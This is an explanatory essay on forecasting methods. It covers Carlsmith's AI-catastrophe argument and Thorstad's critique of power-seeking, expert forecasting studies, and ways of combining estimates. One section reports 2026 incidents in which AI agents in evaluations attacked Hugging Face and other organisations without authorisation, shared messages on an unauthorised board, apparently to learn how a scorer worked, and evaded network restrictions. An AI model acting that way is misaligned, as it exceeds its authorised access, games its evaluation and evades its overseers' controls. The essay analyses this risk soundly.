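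Some reviewers objected that his list sets out what must happen for catastrophe, when it is at least as natural to list what must happen for safety. For example, researchers might have to find a way to make advanced AI safe, every leading company might have to use it, and governments might have to stop anyone who refused. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51%, which leaves a 49% risk. But this list is biased the other way, towards overstating the risk, because some of its requirements may be unnecessary. For instance, a safe method that was also the cheapest wouldn't need much enforcement.

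### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the reviewers, thinks the steps about power-seeking lack support. The third and fourth premises both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals can be expected to seek power because power will help them achieve whatever they ultimately want.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent can fail to pursue something useful to it, or can pursue it without going to extremes. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For a catastrophe to happen, AI systems would have to want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

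Thorstad accepts that training will produce some systems with goals that nobody intended. But a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would fit that description and be harmless. The well-known examples of training gone wrong mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys instead. Language models understand what people mean much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

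He also criticises the best-known attempt to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a simplified version of the proof, an agent can either shut down and stay in that state for ever, or enter a room with three other states and remain in whichever it prefers. Each of the four states has a different reward, and the rewards are shuffled in every possible way. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles. In the rest, an agent that cares about the long run will avoid shutting down. If the room has 99 states, it will avoid shutdown in 99% of the shuffles.

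Thorstad changes the example by replacing the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same calculation, most agents would now choose to count sheep for ever. If that seems absurd because any intelligent agent would see those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and thinking of ten more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Training also doesn't assign rewards by shuffling them among states.

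These criticisms of the proof are convincing. Turner and colleagues themselves only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on their theorem, and his defenders have a good reply to the rest of the critique.

Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power and do a great deal of damage. If companies deploy fifty different systems and each independently has a 2% chance of behaving that way, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That premise is also conditional on the third, so it assumes that dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and still attractive to deploy, but Thorstad drops these conditions when he restates the argument. Also, a model that gives the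 right answer to a moral question may not act on it during a long task.

But one dangerous system among fifty would be easier to contain than fifty, so anyone who relies on "some" to defend the fourth premise should assign a lower probability to the fifth. The reply also makes the argument depend more heavily on the third premise, for which Thorstad thinks the evidence is just as weak. Lowering the fourth premise's probability from 65% to 10% would reduce Carlsmith's original result to 0.8%, and lowering the third's to 10% as well would reduce it to 0.2%.

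### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2023 there was little direct evidence for or against forecasts of AI catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many examples of AI systems exploiting loopholes in the goals people gave them, but no public example of a system with unintended goals seeking power. Some researchers Hadshar interviewed thought such behaviour might appear only in more capable systems that pursued goals more consistently.

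Since then, AI agents have broken into real organisations without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

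These incidents support Carlsmith's first two premises more than the others. The agents could plan, cooperate and hack, and companies clearly want to build systems with those abilities. The incidents don't show that the agents outperform the best human hackers, or that they understood what they could gain from power over people.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Companies trying to build useful products built systems that ignored important limits, so this is evidently easy to do by accident. But Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Carlsmith had expected testing to stop some unsafe systems from being deployed, which was one of his reasons for not putting the premise above 40%.

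The fourth premise is still mostly untested. The agents were in evaluations, not in commercial use, and the damage was far below a trillion dollars. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which looks more like exploiting a loophole than wanting to control people. Still, they gained unauthorized access because it was useful for something else, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. In Thorstad's terms, the agents robbed the bank but gave no sign of wanting to rule the world.

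People also regained control fairly quickly, so the incidents can't show what would happen if a system could resist. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had traced it to its own agents and begun to contain them. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, the kind of correction that Carlsmith thought might prevent a catastrophe. Another incident still followed in September, when, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. None of this bears on the sixth premise, which is a judgment about what would make the future worse.

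After these events, a forecaster could reasonably treat the first two premises as certain and put the fourth at 80%, which would raise Carlsmith's original estimate to about 12%. To reach 50%, she would also have to put the third and fifth at about 81% each, twice his figures, and the incidents don't justify that.

### Why the tournament's two groups disagreed

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause. Alexander found both sets of figures far below his own and asked whether he should lower his estimate.

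In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who were sceptical about AI risk and people who were worried about it could persuade each other. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried domain experts. It found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and the wider effective altruism community, so the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

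Neither group changed its forecasts much. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

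Neither figure is directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave billions of people alive and prosperous, which Carlsmith would probably count as a catastrophe.

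The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how quickly AI's effects will come.

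The two groups disagreed partly because they used different base rates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely, while the worried participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

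But the study didn't measure how much of the gap came from these starting points. The organisers also list more specific disagreements about how soon AI will be far more capable than people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Most of these overlap with Carlsmith's premises, and two people who chose the same base rate could still disagree about every one of them.

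Evidence that arrives by 2030 is unlikely to settle the argument. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. In their example of a fairly informative question, a sceptic who starts at 1% might go up to 3.4% after a worrying result, which is still far below 20%. The sceptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory, and they made their 0.12% estimate three years before the attack on Hugging Face.

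We also can't yet choose between the groups by checking who has been right so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. We therefore can't infer that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low from their low forecasts for AI benchmarks, or that it is right from their success with short-term political questions. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but the organisers don't claim to know how much even a clear win for one side should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

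## Using both methods together

Most forecasters, like the sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, have some evidence to use with each method, usually past cases that only partly fit and a causal argument that may leave something out. They can combine the two methods in several ways, but they always have to decide how far to trust each one.

### Moving an intuition toward the average

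Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a correction for intuitive forecasts in their 1977 report. It has five steps.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes you know or can estimate.
2. Estimate the average outcome and how much the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Estimate r, the correlation between intuitive estimates of this kind and what actually happens. It is 0 if the intuitions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect.
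5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the average:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose similar projects took 7 years on average, an engineer's intuitive estimate is 2 years, and r is 0.3. The combined estimate is 7 + 0.3 × (2 − 7), or 5.5 years.

The correction is needed because people tend to make predictions as extreme as their impressions. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor says that only one in twenty recent books impressed him more than the manuscript he has just read. He would probably predict sales in the top 5%, which makes no allowance for luck, even though he would admit that book sales are hard to predict.

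If the editor has records of past predictions, he can calculate r from them. Otherwise, he can ask himself how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. If he expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and the average for its category is 4,000, the corrected estimate is 8,800. He will probably set r too high, because people remember their striking successes and outcomes seem more predictable in hindsight.

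The forecast also needs a range. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class, or 95% as wide if r is 0.3. If nine in ten of the similar projects took between 4 and 10 years, the engineer's intuition moves the estimate for her project by 18 months but hardly narrows the range, which becomes about 2.6 to 8.4 years.

The average in this formula covers only projects that finished, so the forecaster has to estimate the chance of finishing separately. Corrected estimates also rarely predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but less reassuring for someone who only needs to know whether one technology will be exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky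 also point out that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

### When r is unknown

Nobody can calculate r for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the field has no resolved forecasts to check. Suppose the reference-class estimate is that AGI is 40 years away, and a researcher's intuitive estimate is 5 years. The formula gives 40 years if r is 0, about 30 if it is 0.3, 19 if it is 0.6 and 8.5 if it is 0.9. She should report the whole range, or at least check whether her plans would change within it.

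Kahneman and Tversky suggest placing an unfamiliar question on a scale of predictability, with tomorrow's temperature near one end and stock prices near the other. The date of AGI probably belongs near stock prices, since forecasters have had no feedback on it. A low predictability rating (r) would keep the estimate close to the class average, which is safe only if the class is a good one. In 2022, a low r would have moved a well-founded intuition about AI benchmarks toward the record of "major intellectual achievements by machines" and made it worse.

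Using several reference classes gives some protection. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised looking at the statistics for more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. For AGI they will disagree, so a forecaster who follows this advice will learn that there is a problem but not how to solve it.

Forecasting a different quantity can also help. Development projects in different industries are easier to compare by the percentage they go over budget than by their total cost. Similarly, someone who can't find a reference class for AGI can ask how far off earlier forecasts of AI progress were, much as the AI Futures Project did when it adjusted *AI 2027* to the measured pace of progress. But that mostly shows how well people predict the next year or two.

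### Base rates inside a chain

Suppose the forecaster in the battery example traces her forty chemistries through the four steps. Twenty-four had cells that survived enough charging cycles. Factories could make 12 of those in quantity, 6 of the 12 became cheap enough, and 3 of the 6 went on sale in lorries. The fourth success was one of the other 37, whose developer gave up and sold the design to a bigger firm.

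The base rates for the steps are 60%, 50%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 7.5%. Adding the other route gives 0.075 + 0.925 × 1/37, or 10%, the same as her original base rate. The breakdown also shows the step at which each failure happened, so if the new cell has already passed its tests, she can drop the 16 chemistries that failed at that stage. The base rate for the planned route then rises to 3 in 24, or 12.5%.

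She can also replace a weak figure with one from a larger class. Three successes out of six are weak evidence about lorry makers, and a record of 200 new components offered to them would be better. Those components would all have to be competitively priced, because otherwise she would count the risk of a high price twice.

Splitting a forecast into steps lets forecasters use base rates for some steps even when the whole forecast has no reference class. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain for transformative AGI included wars, pandemics and depressions, which historians can count. Its step about learning faster than humans has no comparable historical record, so forecasters still have to judge it from the details.

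### Checking the parts against the whole

A forecaster whose chain of steps gives an outcome a 31% chance can't consistently give that outcome only 15%. A recent experiment suggests that she should go back to her reasons before changing one figure to match the other.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 forecast real events, along with related questions that limited which probabilities were logically possible. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. A smaller model trained on past questions then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the probabilities.

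| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Revise using the forecasts and the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average ten separate forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Make the smallest changes that remove the contradictions | −2.8% |
| Revise using the forecasts without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% |

(Negative changes are improvements.) The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistency alone doesn't ensure accuracy. Tetlock's foxes were also less accurate after they scaled their probabilities for Canada to add up to 100%. The model experiment didn't include chains of conditional probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence for checking a chain this way. Averaging repeated forecasts is much simpler and gave about two-thirds of the gain.

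### Mixing several models

Suppose one model puts AGI between 2028 and 2032 and another puts it between 2058 and 2062. Averaging the dates gives 2045, which both models exclude. A mixture averages the probabilities instead. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, then

P(AGI in a period) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …

where P₁ is the first model's probability for that period. In the table, both the weights and the forecasts are invented.

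| Model | Weight | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2059 | 2060 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 0.4 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0% |
| Reference class | 0.3 | 4% | 11% | 18% | 67% |
| Chain of steps | 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Mixture | | 17% | 27% | 21% | 35% |

The chain rules out AGI arriving before 2030 and the trend rules out it arriving after 2059, but the mixture gives both periods a substantial probability. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for AI risk, would not do this, because a single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%.

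A mixture also makes it harder to dismiss a model without giving a reason. A forecaster who gives the trend a weight of 0.4 must put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 16% or higher, whatever the other models imply. To put it at 2%, she would have to explain why the trend deserves a weight of no more than 0.05.

The weights should change as evidence arrives. If 2030 begins without AGI, she multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had given to that result, which leaves 0.24, 0.29 and 0.30. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.29, 0.35 and 0.36. Davidson did the same when he reduced the weight of models that had made AGI by 2020 look likely.

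There is no good way to set initial weights for models of AGI timelines, since none has a record of predicting AGI. Equal weights are a reasonable start, but two models that extend METR's time horizons are largely the same model and should share a weight. Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moving toward earlier dates. The people behind those forecasts follow the same news and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be.

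Mixing the methods can also limit the damage from an overconfident model. In an example from *CHAIN* (2026), a forecasting system built on language models found 39 causal routes to an event and calculated a 99.999% chance that at least one would work. Thirty-nine independent routes with a 26% chance each would be enough to produce that figure. The system then averaged this estimate with a direct estimate of 60%, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, for a final forecast of 84%. The event happened, but one example can't show that the weights were right.

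### Conditional trees

A forecaster whose question won't resolve for decades can look for earlier events that would change her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding such events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a population below 5,000.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The events were usually set around 2030, 2050 and 2070. A team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical about AI risk spent about a minute on each question, and the team chose 13 of the questions for longer study.

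A conditional tree includes what the forecaster would believe if an event doesn't happen as well as if it does. For an event c and a final outcome U,

P(U) = P(c) × P(U given c) + P(not c) × P(U given not c)

An event therefore doesn't have to be a necessary step to belong in the tree. The formula also provides a way to check whether someone's answers are consistent. If she gives c a 30% chance and U a 20% chance given c, her overall probability of U must be at least 6%. The survey asked people to revise answers that failed this test.

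The best questions have a high "value of information", which depends on how likely an event is and how far it would move the final forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the final risk at 10%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise it to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 5%. Learning whether it happens would therefore move her forecast by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. For an event that would raise the risk to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the average movement would be about 1 point.

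McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure, the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that an answer should remove. By that measure, the two invented events score about 14% and 2%. The superforecasters' most informative question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding ineffectively, scored 6.3%. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally good, a difference like this would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time.

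Both superforecasters and worried experts gave the top score for 2030 to a question about AI systems cutting people off from money, voting, travel or the internet on a large scale. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' average risk estimate by about 13, from 0.25%, and roughly double the experts', from 17%.

With only eight superforecasters, one person's strong opinion could put a question near the top. The one-minute ratings were also a poor filter, since a question the team picked at random from the bottom half turned out to be the experts' second most informative for 2030. All of these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do, or whether their forecasts improve, until the questions resolve. The four most informative questions are now open for anyone to forecast in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), paired with the question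 about 2100.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers can give language models different instructions for the same questions, which is much cheaper than training people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved that December. The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.22.

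| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Imagine 100 similar cases and count the successes | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate, from rough guesses about the parts | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The two best instructions improved scores by around 5% or 6%. In the main analysis, none of the improvements was clearly distinguishable from chance, but the harm from telling models to use Bayesian reasoning was. The gains from the two best instructions were significant in a simpler test, but that test didn't account for all four models having answered the same questions. In a second study, which added two reasoning models, telling models to start from a base rate and then reason step by step made no difference.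 A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds conditional on related events, made scores worse by 0.023.

A more elaborate system has done better. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) have models first commit to a base probability, usually from a statistical calculation. The models then list relevant facts that the calculation left out and give each one a multiplier for the odds. For example, a base probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 change the odds to 0.30, or a probability of 23%.

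With GPT-5.4, this improved the Brier score by 9% on questions from the prediction market Polymarket (from 0.134 to 0.123) and by 15% on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market (from 0.103 to 0.087), compared with a model that searched the web and reasoned freely. Most of the accuracy came from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adjustments improved the score to 0.094.

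Multiplying the odds is valid only if the facts are independent given the outcome, so the model also had to merge or drop facts with the same underlying cause. Omitting that check raised the score from 0.076 to 0.082, but the test covered only 37 questions. When Cao and colleagues had another language model review the adjustments to stock forecasts, it classified far more effects as exaggerated than as understated.

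The multipliers are a form of Bayesian reasoning, which had made the older models less accurate. Cao's models were newer, could search the web and run calculations, and followed a fixed procedure, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting models, also start with the base rate and then split the question into the few parts that would most change the estimate. The gains are about as large as the gains people got from training in comparison classes. All the evidence comes from short-term questions, many of them about prices with long statistical records.

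### One question from start to finish

The forecaster and her colleague can now try to settle their disagreement about the battery. Her reference class gives a 10% chance of a lorry being on sale by the end of 2036, while his chain gives 31%, or 38% when it includes the chance that a bigger firm takes over the design.

They combine their figures at each step, giving his estimate more weight where he has better evidence. They use Kahneman and Tversky's formula but set the weight by judgment, because the formula's original weight, r, applies to predicted quantities and their figures are probabilities.

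| Step | Base rate | His estimate | Weight on his estimate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell survives enough charging cycles | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 75% |
| A factory can make it in quantity | 50% | 70% | 0.5 | 60% |
| The price falls far enough | 50% | 70% | 0.2 | 54% |
| A lorry maker adopts it and regulators approve | 50% | 80% | 0.2 | 56% |

He gives the first step a high weight because he has early laboratory results, and the last step a low one because nobody knows what lorry makers will want in eight years. Multiplying the weights for all the steps gives 13.6%. They settle on 5% for the other route, which is between the 1 in 37 from her records and his 10%. The total is 0.136 + 0.864 × 0.05, or about 18%.

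They then ask an engineer who hasn't seen either forecast to judge the question as a whole, and she says 30%. When they compare reasons, they find that she expects a government subsidy to cover part of the price. Neither of them had considered this, so they raise the price step to 65%, which brings their total to 21%. She learns from them how often new batteries fail in the factory and lowers her estimate to 25%. They average the two forecasts to get 23%.

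The result depends on how much they trust his judgment. A weight of 0 on all his estimates would have given 10% before the engineer joined them, and a weight of 1 would have given 38%. They report that range along with the 23%, so an investor can see whether any figure within it would change her decision.

Next they choose what to watch. The cell's full test will finish within two years, and they give it a 75% chance of success. If it fails, they would lower their forecast to 2%. To be consistent with their current forecast of 23%, they must raise it to 30% if the test succeeds, because 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 2% = 23%. The result will move their forecast by 10.5 percentage points on average. They also considered following next year's lithium price, but that would move it by only about one point.

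Suppose the cell passes, and a year later a large lorry maker places a provisional order. The forecasters judge that such orders are twice as common for batteries that eventually go on sale as for those that don't. This doubles the odds from 0.43 to 0.86 and raises the forecast from 30% to 46%. They don't change the adoption step in the chain, since raising that as well would count the order twice.
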